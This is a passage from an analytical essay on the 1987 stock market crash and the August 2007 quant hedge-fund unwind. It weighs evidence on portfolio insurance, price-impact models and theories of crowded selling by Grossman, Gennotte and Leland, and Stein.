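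The committee appointed by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange took a similar view to the CFTC's. Its members were three finance professors, Merton Miller, Burton Malkiel and Myron Scholes, and a lawyer, John Hawke. Scholes had helped develop the option model behind portfolio insurance, and the exchange made its money from futures, but the committee's arguments still deserve an answer. Miller, Hawke and colleagues (1988), in *Final Report of the Committee of Inquiry*, pointed out that other investors put three to five times as much selling pressure on the New York exchange as the insurers did through futures. The SEC staff had found that insurance and arbitrage made up no more than 20 percent of the volume in S&P 500 stocks on Monday, but more than 60 percent in three ten-minute intervals between 1:00 and 2:00. The committee objected to the use of such short intervals, arguing that because an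 exchange records trades one after another, there must be even shorter intervals in which almost every trade was an insurer's.

The objection is fair, but the committee's own test was not much better. At its request, the exchange's staff compared price changes over 15-minute intervals on Monday and Tuesday with trading by pension funds and broker-dealers, and found no statistically reliable relation. The two days contained only about fifty such intervals, and "pension funds" is a wider category than portfolio insurers. The committee also wrote that no reliable method existed for linking price changes in an active market to particular buyers or sellers, and if that is right, the staff's failure to find a relation is weak evidence that none existed.

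Miller and colleagues also doubted that portfolio insurance had done much to push prices up before the crash. Even if pension funds had moved an extra $30 billion into shares because they felt insured, that would have been less than 5 percent of the roughly $600 billion that US shares gained between January and August. But this comparison assumes that a dollar of buying adds about a dollar to the value of the market. It can add far more, and the dispute over the crash is about how much more. Miller and colleagues conceded that fear of further insurance sales may have caused as much frantic selling during the crash as the sales themselves, although they wrote that this would be difficult to document.

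### Other countries

Portfolio insurance was mainly an American practice, but share prices crashed almost everywhere. Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, compared 23 national markets and found that 19 had fallen by more than 20 percent. In local currency, the US fall was the fifth smallest. Countries with computer-directed trading had smaller falls on average than those without it. The best predictor of a market's fall was its beta, which measures how strongly its returns had followed a world index between 1981 and September 1987. Once Roll took beta into account, differences in how exchanges worked explained little.

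Roll's follow-up, *Price volatility, international market links, and their implications for regulatory policies* (1989), called the similarity between countries uncanny and said it cast doubt on explanations that applied to only one of them. Few of the American investigators had paid much attention to this problem. A Los Angeles Times article (1988) criticized the US reports for ignoring foreign markets, and the Task Force's main text described the falls abroad as a predictable response to the fall in New York.

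Roll's comparison shows that a market could crash without portfolio insurers. It can't rule out that American insurers helped start a fall that then spread, because beta measures how far each market moves when the world market moves, not what caused the world market to move. Several Asian markets began falling sharply on Monday before New York opened, but American selling could still have contributed, since New York had already fallen for three days by then and insurers had sold $2.1 billion of futures on Friday.

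There is some direct evidence that the fear spread from New York. In *Investor Behavior in the October 1987 Stock Market Crash: The Case of Japan*, Shiller, Konya and Tsutsui asked Japanese institutional investors what they had thought during the crash. The investors recalled thinking most about the fall in US share prices and giving American news more weight than Japanese news. These memories are not entirely reliable, especially if they formed after the press had settled on an explanation. Still, if investors in Tokyo sold because New York had fallen, Roll's comparison of 23 markets does not provide 23 independent tests.

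### What investors said

Shiller sent his American questionnaires to both individuals and institutions at the time of the crash, and received nearly 1,000 replies. *Investor Behavior in the October 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Shiller, 1987) found that no news story or rumour from the Monday of the crash or the weekend before explained what investors did. The importance they gave to the previous week's news was only slightly related to whether they bought or sold. Most blamed the crash on the psychology of other investors. Both buyers and sellers generally said they had thought the market was overvalued before the crash, which fits the suggestion that prices were due to fall anyway.

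The survey is evidence against the view that the market was responding to fresh information. It also suggests a different explanation from the Task Force's, that investors sold because falling prices made them anxious, whether or not they used a formula. Thirty years later, Shiller still thought panic was at least as much to blame as the computer programs, according to Business Insider's *Most people got the cause of Black Monday's stock market crash wrong* (2017).

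But investors can report only what they noticed. Someone who sold at noon on Monday because prices were plunging would truthfully say so, whether frightened individuals or a few pension funds had pushed them down. The replies are therefore better evidence of why selling spread than of where it began.

### How far could these sales move the market?

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of denominator. The insurers' $4 billion of futures sales on Monday was 43 percent of the futures volume the Task Force could identify, excluding market makers. If all the unidentified sales came from other investors, the insurers' share drops to about 30 percent. Their share was 21 percent of all futures traded that day and, by the Chicago committee's estimate, 20 to 30 percent of New York share sales. Leland and Rubinstein, replying for the vendors, compared Monday's insurance sales with the value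 of the entire US stock market and got 0.2 percent.

They asked whether selling one share in 500 could lower prices by 20 percent. That would imply a demand elasticity of 0.01, meaning a price cut of 1 percent attracts buyers for only another 0.01 percent of the shares. They found this absurd for a market considered one of the most liquid in the world. Many financial economists agreed. Studies of single stocks had suggested that selling 1 percent of a company's shares lowered the price by 1 percent at most. Michael Brennan and Eduardo Schwartz calculated in 1989 that the insurers' sales should have had about a hundredth of the effect needed to explain the crash.

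Albert Kyle, who had served on the Task Force's staff, came back to the question decades later with Anna Obizhaeva. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, argued that economists had been wrong to apply estimates from single stocks directly to the whole market. They think of trading as a flow of separate bets, each a decision to buy or sell made independently of the others. In a busier market, bets arrive more often, and a typical bet is a smaller part of the day's volume. An order for 25 percent of daily volume is thus far more unusual in the market as a whole than in one stock, and should move the price further. Their formula is

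$$\Delta \ln P = \frac{\kappa}{10^4}\left(\frac{PV}{P^*V^*}\right)^{1/3}\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma^*}\right)^{4/3}\frac{Q}{0.01\,V}$$

The left-hand side is the change in the logarithm of the price, which nearly equals the percentage change for small moves. $Q$ is the size of the order, $V$ is the normal daily volume, $PV$ is that volume in dollars, and $\sigma$ is the daily volatility. The starred values belong to a benchmark stock that trades $40 million a day and has a daily volatility of 2 percent. Kyle and Obizhaeva estimated that $\kappa$ is 5, using more than 400,000 orders that US institutions placed between 2001 and 2005 when moving portfolios from one manager to another.

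An order for 1 percent of the benchmark stock's daily volume moves its price by 0.05 percent, and an order for 25 percent moves it by 1.25 percent. In a whole market that trades $270 billion a day, 6,750 times as much as the benchmark stock, and has half the volatility, the same fraction of daily volume moves the price about 7.5 times as far. The higher volume multiplies the effect by about 19, and the lower volatility reduces it to about 40 percent of that. Selling 25 percent of the day's volume therefore lowers the market by around 9.4 percent. If prices fell only in proportion to the share of the market sold, the same sale would lower them by about 0.1 percent.

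Kyle and Obizhaeva estimate that portfolio insurers' sales in October 1987 equaled 67 percent of average daily volume. The conventional approach predicts that sales of this size would lower prices by 0.63 percent, while their formula predicts 16.8 percent. Prices actually fell 32 percent. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that very fast selling and the breakdown of trading systems may explain why the fall was larger than their formula predicts.

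To their credit, they took $\kappa$ from ordinary orders rather than choosing a value that would fit the crash. But the formula has to work for a market with about 500 times the trading activity of the busiest single stocks, where nobody can check it except against a few crashes. They tested it on five. It was close for Société Générale's sales in 2008, when the bank closed a rogue trader's positions. It predicted a fall of 10.8 percent, and the market fell 9.4 percent. For 1929 it predicted 46 percent and the fall was 25 percent, and for the "flash crash" of May 2010 it predicted 0.6 percent and the fall was 5.1 percent. In all five cases, prices had collapsed and someone later published how much the sellers had sold. A fair test would also include large sales after which prices moved little. They left out August 2007 because no one had published the size of the sales.

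They also expect crashes caused by large bets to be short-lived, which is hard to reconcile with how little the Dow had recovered by 26 October. The 16.8 percent suggests that the insurers' sales could have caused a large part of the fall, but it doesn't establish that they caused half of it. It does undermine the vendors' claim that the sales were far too small to matter.

The idea of separate bets also helps explain why crowding is dangerous. Thousands of independent orders partly cancel out, because some investors buy while others sell. Kyle and Obizhaeva treat the portfolio insurers' sales as a single bet because all the sellers had the same motive, even though the firms ran separate programmes for separate clients. In their framework, the bet's size was about six standard deviations from that of a typical order.

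### What the records can settle

The Chicago committee was right that other investors sold far more than the insurers on Monday. Those investors also bought far more. Subtracting each group's purchases from its sales in the Task Force's tables gives a different picture of the day:

| Group, Monday 19 October | Net futures sales | Net share sales |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio insurers | $3.9 billion | $1.3 billion |
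| Mutual funds | −$0.1 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Trading institutions | −$1.9 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Other pension funds | $0.2 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Other financial institutions | $0.2 billion | −$1.3 billion |

A minus sign means that the group bought more than it sold. The insurers sold about $5.2 billion more than they bought, far more than any other group in the table. The share figures include index arbitrage, but the Task Force listed the arbitrageurs' futures purchases separately, so the trading and financial institutions probably bought even more on balance than the table suggests. The table omits individual investors, who may have sold heavily. The CFTC's survey puts the insurers' net futures sales at nearly 28,000 contracts, compared with about 33,500 in the Task Force's tables. Even so, among the large institutions whose trades the Task Force could trace, the insurers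 were the main net sellers and most of the others were net buyers.

The records are strong evidence of who sold, but not of why prices fell. If every investor decided overnight that shares were worth a fifth less, prices could drop by a fifth with hardly any trading. Monday's fall may have been partly a revaluation like this, in which case the portfolio insurers were selling into a market that was already falling. Transaction records can't separate the effect of any revaluation from the effect of the insurers' selling.

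Insurers would still have done some of their selling without the formula. Fund managers told the CFTC's staff that they would have sold shares if they had been unable to hedge with futures. But the formulas called for much more selling than took place. Insurers sold a net $11 billion or so of futures and shares between 14 and 20 October, according to the Task Force's tables, which have no figures for their share trades on the 14th. The CFTC found that many firms had cut back or abandoned the sales their plans required. If all the insurers had followed their formulas to the end, they would have sold roughly two to three times as much.

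## What reconstructed portfolios show about August 2007

Nobody has been able to tally who sold what in August 2007, as the Presidential Task Force did for October 1987. The losses fell on hedge funds and banks' own trading desks, which treat their positions as trade secrets. Their brokers and lenders knew more but had to keep it confidential, and no US regulator had the power to demand the data. Khandani and Lo had to rely on simulated strategies, so their results hold only to the extent that those strategies resemble what the funds did.

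### Buying losers and selling winners

The test strategy in the first paper comes from academic research of 1990, some of it Lo's own. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short the ones that did better. The weight of share $i$ on day $t$ is

$$\omega_{i,t} = -\frac{1}{N}\left(R_{i,t-1} - R_{m,t-1}\right)$$

where $R_{i,t-1}$ is the share's return on the previous day, $N$ is the number of shares, and $R_{m,t-1}$ is their average return. A positive weight means buying and a negative one means selling short. The weights add up to zero, so the strategy always holds as much as it has sold short.

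Suppose three shares returned 5, 2 and −4 percent yesterday, an average of 1 percent. The first two beat the average by 4 points and 1 point, and the third fell short by 5 points. The formula gives weights of −1.33, −0.33 and +1.67 percent. Only the proportions matter, so for every $100 of the third share it buys, the fund sells short $80 of the first and $20 of the second. If the first share falls 1 percent today, the third rises 1 percent and the second doesn't change, the fund makes 80 cents on the first and $1 on the third, a total of $1.80. If the first and third shares move 1 percent in the opposite directions instead, it loses $1.80.

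Like a market maker, the strategy often trades with people in a hurry, and it profits because prices tend to move back a little afterwards. It loses money when the shares it has bought keep falling, as they may while someone sells a large portfolio over several days. Its losses can therefore be a sign of such a sale, even if no fund traded in exactly this way.

No fund earned what the formula earned on paper. In 1995 it returned an average of 1.38 percent a day, or 345 percent a year, before the cost of trading thousands of shares daily. By 2006 the average had dropped to 0.15 percent a day. Khandani and Lo attributed the decline to competition, better trading technology and calmer markets, and used it to estimate how much the funds had borrowed. US margin rules normally limit leverage to 2, and Khandani and Lo call returns at that level unleveraged. A manager would have needed leverage of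 nearly 8 to earn in 2006 what the strategy had earned in 1998.

The daily results for the week, alongside the S&P 500, were:

| Date | S&P 500 | Test strategy, leverage of 2 | Test strategy, leverage of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 6 Aug | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tue 7 Aug | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wed 8 Aug | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thu 9 Aug | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Fri 10 Aug | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

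At a leverage of 2, the strategy lost 6.85 percent from Tuesday to Thursday, which was 7.6 times the standard deviation of its daily returns in 2006. Friday's gain made up most of that loss. A fund with a leverage of 8 that kept its positions the same size all week would have lost 1.7 percent of its starting capital. If it had closed half of them on Thursday evening, it would have lost about 13.6 percent, and if it had closed them all, about 25 percent. Most of the damage therefore depended on whether a fund could keep its positions through Friday.

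These figures are in the same range as the losses reported in the press. The Wall Street Journal reported that one fund at Highbridge Capital Management was down 18 percent for the month by Wednesday 8 August, and another 5.2 percent. At a leverage of 8, the test strategy had lost about 15 percent by then. Renaissance Technologies told investors that a key fund had lost 8.7 percent so far in August, Tykhe Capital's largest fund had lost about 20 percent, and Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities Fund lost more than 30 percent in the week. The match is loose, because any leverage between about 3 and 10 would put the simulated loss between those of the two Highbridge funds. In their second paper, Khandani and Lo wrote that leverage ratios of 4 to 10 were common among such funds, but they didn't say how they knew.

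The results by company size provide better support. Khandani and Lo also ran the strategy on ten groups of companies ranked by market value. From Tuesday to Thursday, at a leverage of 2, it lost 3.5 percent among the largest companies and between 8 and 9.5 percent in four of the eight middle groups, but made 2.5 percent among the smallest. Large funds would have had good reason to concentrate on the middle groups, because the strategy had earned little on the biggest companies and shares in the smallest trade too thinly for a big fund. There is no obvious reason for a general shock to share prices to cause this pattern.

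Still, the Credit Suisse/Tremont index of market-neutral hedge funds lost just 0.39 percent in August, and the test strategy's daily returns for the month add up to a gain of 2 percent at a leverage of 2. A few funds could have been ruined without moving the index much, but the average fund either recovered quickly or held different positions.

### The unwind hypothesis

Khandani and Lo's unwind hypothesis begins with someone closing one or more large market-neutral portfolios on Tuesday 7 August. They inferred that the portfolios were market-neutral because the S&P 500 rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, and a hurried sale of a large ordinary portfolio should have pushed it down. The seller may have been a firm with several strategies that was losing money on mortgage investments and sold shares because they were easier to sell. The timing fits this explanation because month-end valuations take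 several business days, so managers may have only just seen the full extent of their July losses.

The seller's trades then moved prices against every fund with the same positions. Khandani and Lo thought there would be many such funds, because managers had studied the same price history and found the same patterns, such as that shares that are cheap relative to earnings tend to do well. Many also built their portfolios with the same commercial risk software, from MSCI/BARRA, Northfield or APT. The overlap extended to "130/30" funds, which hold $130 of shares and sell $30 short for every $100 invested. Investors had put about $75 billion into these funds.

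By Wednesday evening the test strategy had lost 16 percent in two days at a leverage of 8. Many managers then cut their positions, by choice or because they had hit limits set by their lenders. This was prudent for each fund, but on Thursday they were all selling the same shares and buying back the same shares they had shorted, and the strategy lost another 11 percent. Khandani and Lo suggested that funds that mainly own shares were also cutting back by then, which would help explain the 3 percent fall in the S&P 500. The Wall Street Journal pointed to other reasons for that fall, including growing concern about mortgages and the French bank BNP Paribas's decision to suspend withdrawals from three mortgage-related funds.

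On Friday prices moved back, either because the sellers had finished or because new investors had spotted the bargains. This rebound is the best evidence for the hypothesis that forced selling had moved prices. If investors had learned something bad about the companies, or if the old patterns in share prices had stopped holding, prices should have stayed near Thursday's levels. August 2007 looks much more like a temporary effect of forced selling than October 1987 does. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's staff could point out that the market had hardly recovered a week after the 1987 crash.

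The rebound could have followed either a forced or a voluntary initial sale. Khandani and Lo acknowledged that several managers might have separately decided to reduce leverage because credit markets were in trouble, without realising how many others held the same positions. The resulting losses would have made other funds sell too. Khandani and Lo's simulation cannot distinguish this from a single fund's margin call. If this is what happened, crowding can cause losses even when no fund is in trouble at the start.

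They also ran the test on August and September 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed after Russia defaulted on its debt. They found no sign of stress in the strategy, and suggested that in 1998 fewer firms combined bond trading with this kind of share trading, less money followed the strategy, and funds borrowed less. All three may be true, but the comparison cannot show how much each mattered. Their table also shows a loss of 1.6 percent on 31 August 1998 and a gain of 6.6 percent the next day. The strategy rebounded suddenly in both years, but only the 2007 rebound followed three days of heavy losses.

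### Five factors and 805 million trades

The test strategy uses only the previous day's returns, while many funds chose shares by factors that change slowly. In their second paper, Khandani and Lo simulated five factor portfolios from shares in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US companies. Three of the factors measure how cheap a share is by comparing its price with the company's book value, earnings or cash flow. The fourth, price momentum, is the share's return over the past year, excluding the latest month. The fifth, earnings momentum, compares the latest quarter's earnings with those of a year earlier, adjusted for how much that growth usually varies. For each factor, they ranked the shares into ten groups every month, bought equal amounts of the top tenth and sold short equal amounts of the bottom tenth.

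They combined this with a record of about 805 million individual trades between July and September 2007. The record gives the time, price and size of each trade but not who made it, so it is much less useful for determining responsibility than the customer data for 1987 futures trading. It does allow a reconstruction at five-minute intervals.

The three portfolios of cheap shares began to lose value at the start of July, while the two momentum portfolios gained. This is weak evidence of selling by funds, because shares that look cheap often belong to companies in financial difficulty, and those would suffer in a credit squeeze anyway. Khandani and Lo therefore looked at the volume of trading as well. If funds were closing factor portfolios, trading should have increased at both ends of the ranking. For each day they fitted the equation

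$$\text{TO}_{i,t} = \gamma_t + \sum_{f=1}^{5}\delta_{f,t}\,\lvert D_{i,f}-5.5\rvert + \eta_{i,t}$$

$\text{TO}_{i,t}$ is the fraction of company $i$'s shares that changed hands on day $t$, and $D_{i,f}$ is the company's rank from 1 to 10 on factor $f$. Each company's score is the distance between its rank and the midpoint of 5.5, so companies ranked 1 or 10 score 4.5 and those ranked 5 or 6 score 0.5. The coefficient $\delta_{f,t}$ measures how much extra trading goes with a more extreme rank, $\gamma_t$ is the day's baseline, and $\eta_{i,t}$ is the part of trading that the ranks don't explain.

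In early August the ranks explained more than 10 percent of the differences in trading between shares. Before July they had never explained more than 5 percent, but they stayed above that level for the last three months of the sample. Total volume on the New York Stock Exchange also rose to an average of 3.6 billion shares a day in the week of 6 August, then fell back to 1.9 billion two weeks later.

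Khandani and Lo concluded that the unwinding began in July and continued until the end of 2007. The evidence is reasonable for July and August but weaker for the autumn, because a fund rebuilding its positions in October would add to trading volume just as a fund unwinding them would.

It was also getting harder to trade without moving prices. Khandani and Lo estimated that price impact rose by half between 2 July and 26 July. They calculated that a $5,000 trade now moved the price as much as a $353,000 trade had at the start of the month. The increase of one half is the safer figure, because the dollar comparison depends on their assumption that price impact grows with the logarithm of a trade's size, which means large trades move prices only slightly more than small ones.

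### Two mornings

They used a faster version of the first strategy to find out when the selling was heaviest. Every five minutes, it buys the 10% of shares that have just performed worst and sells short the 10% that have performed best, then closes the positions five minutes later. In the two weeks before 6 August, its daily average return ranged from 3.5 to 7.1 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per five-minute interval. The strategy loses money when prices keep moving in the same direction, so a loss among shares with extreme ranks on a particular factor suggests that someone is closing a portfolio built on that factor.

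The reconstructed portfolios show a short unwind on Wednesday 1 August, from about 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. The portfolios based on book value and earnings fell, while the other three rose a little. Khandani and Lo inferred that the seller held shares that were cheap by those two measures and had bet against the others. Over the day, the five-minute strategy made money on the market as a whole but lost money on shares with extreme ranks for book value or earnings momentum.

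The second unwind began when the market opened on Monday 6 August and lasted until about 1:00 p.m. The five-minute strategy lost money for the day on all five factor groups and, for the first time in the period studied, on the whole S&P 1500. The selling seemed concentrated in financial companies. The daily version of the strategy in the first paper had made money that Monday, so that test missed the start of the unwind.

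Khandani and Lo identified these times by looking for sudden bends in graphs, without a statistical test of whether such bends were rare. They also tried to identify the shares affected on 6 August by counting how often each one caused the five-minute strategy a loss. If every share were equally likely to be in the top or bottom tenth, each would cause a loss in an average of 7.6 of the day's 76 intervals. Radian, a mortgage insurer, caused a loss in 35. Many of the other shares that caused losses most often were those of mortgage lenders, home builders and banks.

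The count does not prove much, because shares are not equally likely to be in the extreme groups. A share with very large price swings could be there nearly all the time, and it would then cause about 38 losses by chance alone. Radian's price movement that day is more telling. The shares opened at $23.27, traded as high as $24.50 and as low as $17.44, a quarter below the opening price, and closed at $23.23. Lasting bad news about the company would not produce that pattern, although a rumour that turned out to be false might.

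### When the market makers stepped back

On Wednesday 8 August the five-minute strategy lost 18.7 basis points per interval, many times its losses on Monday and Tuesday. But trading in shares with extreme factor ranks was not much more unusual than earlier in the week, except when shares were ranked by price momentum. Khandani and Lo concluded that the selling alone could not explain losses this large. They suggested that hedge funds acting as unofficial market makers had lost money on Monday and Tuesday, realised that more selling was coming than they could absorb, and withdrew, so each sale moved the price further.

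A market maker who stayed in the market would have earned high returns. Positions that the daily version of the strategy took based on Wednesday's returns made 8.2 percent over five days at a leverage of 2, and positions based on Thursday's made 9 percent. But a fund with high leverage might not have survived long enough to earn them. At a leverage of 8, the price momentum portfolio lost about 31 percent over Wednesday and Thursday.

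There is less evidence that market makers withdrew than there is for the rest of the account. The simulation shows that making markets would have been unprofitable that week, but it doesn't show that anyone stopped. Heavier selling could have produced the same losses even if every market maker had kept trading. The timing also fits poorly, because the estimated price impact of a trade jumped suddenly on Friday 10 August, two days after the supposed withdrawal, when the factor portfolios were already recovering. It stayed high until the end of the following week.

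Khandani and Lo's second paper changed their explanation considerably. In 2007 they had described a sudden liquidation on 7 and 8 August, and only conjectured that some selling had started earlier. A year later they described weeks of gradual selling that became a crisis when it sped up and buyers left. They also withdrew a remark that some professionals already knew what had happened, and now thought that "industry participants directly involved" might not have been fully aware of what was going on around them.

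### Did the models fail?

Analysts at the affected firms reached similar conclusions early. Khandani and Lo quote Matthew Rothman of Lehman Brothers, who blamed the losses on "a liquidity based deleveraging phenomena" in a report first released on Thursday 9 August. His explanation implied that prices should recover, and they did the next day. Goldman Sachs Asset Management found similar losses in Japan, Britain and the rest of Europe, so the selling went beyond a single US portfolio.

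Goldman's analysts also wrote that there had been no obvious warning signs and that no one could have forecast the extent of the selling. Their firm had an interest in saying so, since one of its funds had lost more than 30 percent. David Viniar, Goldman's chief financial officer, said the firm had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed the bell curve, the chance of one such move on a given day would be about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁸. Measured against its 2006 volatility, the test strategy's worst day was only about 5.5 standard deviations. Viniar's number therefore reflects Goldman's model more than the rarity of the event. Khandani and Lo thought it disingenuous to call a strategy successful except in 25-standard-deviation events. They thought that either extreme returns were much more common than the bell curve implies, or volatility sometimes jumped.

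A model for choosing shares can be sound while the model of its risks is wrong. Khandani and Lo illustrate this with a strategy that buys every share with an odd identification number and sells short every share with an even one. If several large funds followed this rule and one liquidated in a hurry, the others would lose money, even though the numbers have nothing to do with the companies. So the losses of August 2007 are not evidence that value or momentum had stopped predicting returns, and the rebound suggests that they still did, at least over that week.

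The odd-and-even example also shows that overlap is enough to spread losses, though probably not enough to turn them into a rout. At a leverage of 2, the test strategy lost under 7 percent in three days, which few lenders would have treated as an emergency. At a leverage of 8, it lost a quarter of the fund's capital. Leverage made the losses large enough to force more selling, and overlap determined who that selling hurt. Nobody outside the funds has measured leverage or overlap directly, so the reconstruction cannot show how much lower either would have had to be to prevent the crisis.

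The risk models went wrong because they estimated future losses from past price swings, and the past contained no mass exit from these positions. The strategies also tended to calm the market while money was flowing into them, since they bought what others were selling. Khandani and Lo argued that this lowered measured volatility, which managers then used to justify more leverage. A fund's measured risk could therefore be at its lowest when the fund was most exposed to others like it.

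Some investors might accept such risks knowingly. Khandani and Lo compare an even chance of gaining $75,000 or $25,000 with a 98 percent chance of gaining $100,000 and a 2 percent chance of losing $1 million. The second gamble gains $78,000 on average and the first only $50,000, so a well-capitalised investor could reasonably prefer the second. On this view, the losses of August 2007 were an acceptable part of the business, provided that managers, lenders and clients all understood what they had agreed to.

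Rothman's later reports suggest that they did not. He wrote that the risk models had understated the danger because no one had calibrated them for "quant managers/models becoming our own asset class, creating our own contagion". If he was right, the funds shared a set of positions and also a misjudgment about how many other traders were doing the same thing, rather than about the companies.

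## Why similar traders can sell together without foreseeing it

We can't tell from Rothman's remark about contagion whether a careful manager could have found out how many other funds held the same positions. Economists were working on versions of this problem before the 1987 crash. Four theories describe how traders who each act sensibly on what they know can still sell at the same time, at prices they did not expect. The theories differ in what information the traders lack, and some fit one episode much better than the other.

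### What traders can learn from the price of a put

Grossman (1987), in *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility*, argued that a put and a copy of it are not interchangeable. If much of the market buys exchange-traded puts to be out of shares before they have fallen 25 percent, demand makes those puts expensive. Some investors then go without the protection. Others, who have cash, realise that they may soon be able to buy shares cheaply, and keep money ready. An investor who copies a put neither sends nor receives this price signal, even though the true cost of the copy depends on how many other people are making one.

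Grossman's model has three dates. At the first, a fraction $f$ of investors adopt a formula for selling after a fall. Market makers and others who hope to profit from temporary price moves, whom Grossman calls market timers, decide at the same date how much capital to keep available. If they put it into mortgages, for example, they can't get it out cheaply at short notice. At the second date news arrives and the formulas produce their orders. At the third, the price settles at the level that the news justifies. The price at the second date must satisfy

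$$X + (1-f)\,Y + f\,Z = 100\%$$

where $X$ is the percentage of all shares that market timers want to hold. $Y$ and $Z$ are the percentages that buy-and-hold investors and insured investors would want if each group made up the whole market.

If a fifth of the market is insured and bad news cuts $Z$ from 100 to 60 percent, other investors must buy 8 percent of all shares. Buy-and-hold investors barely react to a lower price, so market timers must buy most of those shares. The price must fall further if the timers have kept less capital free.

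If the market timers know $f$, they can keep the right amount of capital free. They can also do this without knowing $f$ if suitable puts are trading. If puts were too cheap for the number of people who wanted protection, investors would buy them instead of running a formula, and the price would rise. If puts were too expensive, someone would sell them and use the formula to cover the risk. The timers can therefore use the price to work out how volatile shares are likely to be.

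Without such a put, market timers have to guess how much portfolio insurers will sell. Grossman imagines that half the time nobody uses portfolio insurance and half the time most investors do. For illustration, say the insurers' sales after bad news are either nothing or $20 billion. Market timers who can't tell which to expect might set aside $10 billion, which is unnecessary in the first case and far too little in the second. Because the money often sits idle, keeping it ready earns them less, so they may set aside even less.

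A traded put would make the selling easier to foresee but might not reduce it, because a dealer who sells puts may hedge them with the same formula the insurers use. Market timers could also learn about the insurers by noticing that prices had become more volatile. Grossman accepted that this would work if the use of insurance changed slowly, but in 1987 it was growing fast.

Grossman did not claim that portfolio insurance had already made prices more volatile, and he described the problem as one that "may not now exist, and may never exist". His *Program Trading and Market Volatility* (1988) examined ten months of daily figures from the New York Stock Exchange and found no relation between volatility and the intensity of program trading. That counts against a steady daily effect. But program trading includes index arbitrage as well as portfolio insurance, and his theory is mainly about the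 rare days when many hidden sell orders are triggered together.

October 1987 fits the theory in that specialists and other buyers had far too little capital ready for the sales that the formulas required. But by Friday traders could see that the insurers were behind on their selling, and some apparently sold ahead of them. In Grossman's model, people who learn of future sales prepare to buy instead. That is plausible with months of notice, but over a single weekend they may expect to make more by selling first.

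### How a small fall becomes a large one

Suppose a 1 percent fall triggers sales that lower prices by a further $g$ percent. The second fall triggers more sales, which lower prices again, and so on. An initial fall of $x$ grows to

$$x + gx + g^2x + \dots = \frac{x}{1-g}$$

provided that $g$ is below 1.

Suppose insurers sell $1.2 billion of shares for each 1 percent fall, and each billion dollars of sales lowers prices by 0.4 percent. Then $g$ is 0.48 and the initial fall nearly doubles, so news that would have lowered prices by 5 percent lowers them by 9.6 percent. If the insurers sell $1.8 billion instead, $g$ is 0.72 and the fall becomes about 3.6 times as large, or 17.9 percent. The two sales figures correspond to the low and high estimates of insured money in 1987, if investors sell 20 percent of their shares after a 10 percent fall. The 0.4 percent price impact is an assumption.

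Insured money is only 50 percent larger in the second case, but the amount the formulas add to the fall almost triples, from 4.6 to 12.9 percentage points. This makes the danger hard to learn from experience. With $15 billion insured, which may be roughly the amount at the start of 1987, the same bad news would have lowered prices by 5.7 percent, instead of 5 percent without the formulas. Few people would have noticed the extra 0.7 of a percentage point, and it would have been a poor guide to what might happen in October.

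The result depends heavily on the assumed price impact. The formula that Kyle and Obizhaeva applied to the 1987 sales implies a fall of more than 1 percent per billion dollars sold, while the conventional approach implies about 0.05 percent. The insurers' feedback would add only about 6 percent to any fall at the lower figure, but at the higher one $g$ is above 1 and each round of selling is larger than the one before. The fall then continues until the sellers finish or give up, or until new buyers arrive. Many insurers gave up in October 1987, so we cannot use the simple sum to calculate how far prices would have fallen.

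### When investors mistake the sales for bad news

Leland and Rubinstein had found it absurd that selling one share in 500 could lower the market by 20 percent. Two years later, in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, Gennotte and Leland (1990) offered an explanation of how relatively little selling might do so. They argued that markets are much less liquid than traditional models implied, because investors use the price itself to judge what shares are worth.

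Suppose a pension fund's sale lowers the price of a share by $1. The price need not fall further if everyone knows that the fund is following a formula, but otherwise investors may suspect that the seller has heard bad news. Suppose, for illustration, that they lower their estimate of the share's value by 80 cents, on average, for every dollar that the price falls. Their lower bids take the price down another 80 cents, which leads them to cut their estimates by another 64 cents, and so on, for a total fall of $5. The arithmetic is the same as before with $g$ at 0.8, but the later falls require hardly any trading.

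In Gennotte and Leland's model, some investors have private information about what shares will be worth, some know something about why others are selling, and the rest know only the price. Investors can reasonably read a falling price as a sign that someone has bad news, because it often is. They misread it when they don't realise how much of the selling comes from hedging.

Prices can also jump. Normally a lower price attracts buyers, but insurers want fewer shares as the price falls, and so do investors who take the fall as bad news. Total demand may therefore shrink as the price falls over some range. Supply can then match demand at two prices, one high and one much lower, with no stable price between them. If a little more bad news makes the high price unsustainable, the market drops to the low one. Gennotte and Leland found that this could happen even with relatively little hedging.

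On this theory, portfolio insurers should announce their sales in advance. The brokerage Kidder Peabody had already tried this for LOR, to show that the seller was not acting on private information. Traders called the practice sunshine trading. Grossman reported that the firm could not announce the trades fully because doing so might have broken exchange rules against prearranged trades. Leland had an interest in blaming the crash on poor disclosure rather than on portfolio insurance, which he had invented, but that does not make the theory wrong.

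Gennotte and Leland built their theory to explain the 1987 crash, and it does explain how prices could fall much further than the volume of portfolio insurers' sales would suggest. But portfolio insurance was well known by then, and the press had already reported worries about it. If the investors in Shiller's survey who blamed other people's psychology thought so at the time, they also had little reason to think the companies were worth less. The theory is more convincing if many investors knew about portfolio insurance but could not tell which sales came from the insurers in the chaos of that Monday.

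### Not knowing how many others are in the trade

Stein (2009), in *Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency*, asked whether prices become more accurate as professional traders seeking to profit from mispriced shares take over more of the market. One obstacle is that a trader often cannot know how many others are using the same strategy.

Some strategies don't have this problem. If a fund's assets are worth $100 a share and its shares trade at $90, traders can buy until the price reaches $100. Each purchase narrows the gap, so latecomers can see that most of the profit has gone. Stein called strategies without such a reference point "unanchored". A momentum trader, for example, buys shares that have recently risen, without estimating their value. If many others have already bought, the price will have risen further, and the shares will look even more attractive.

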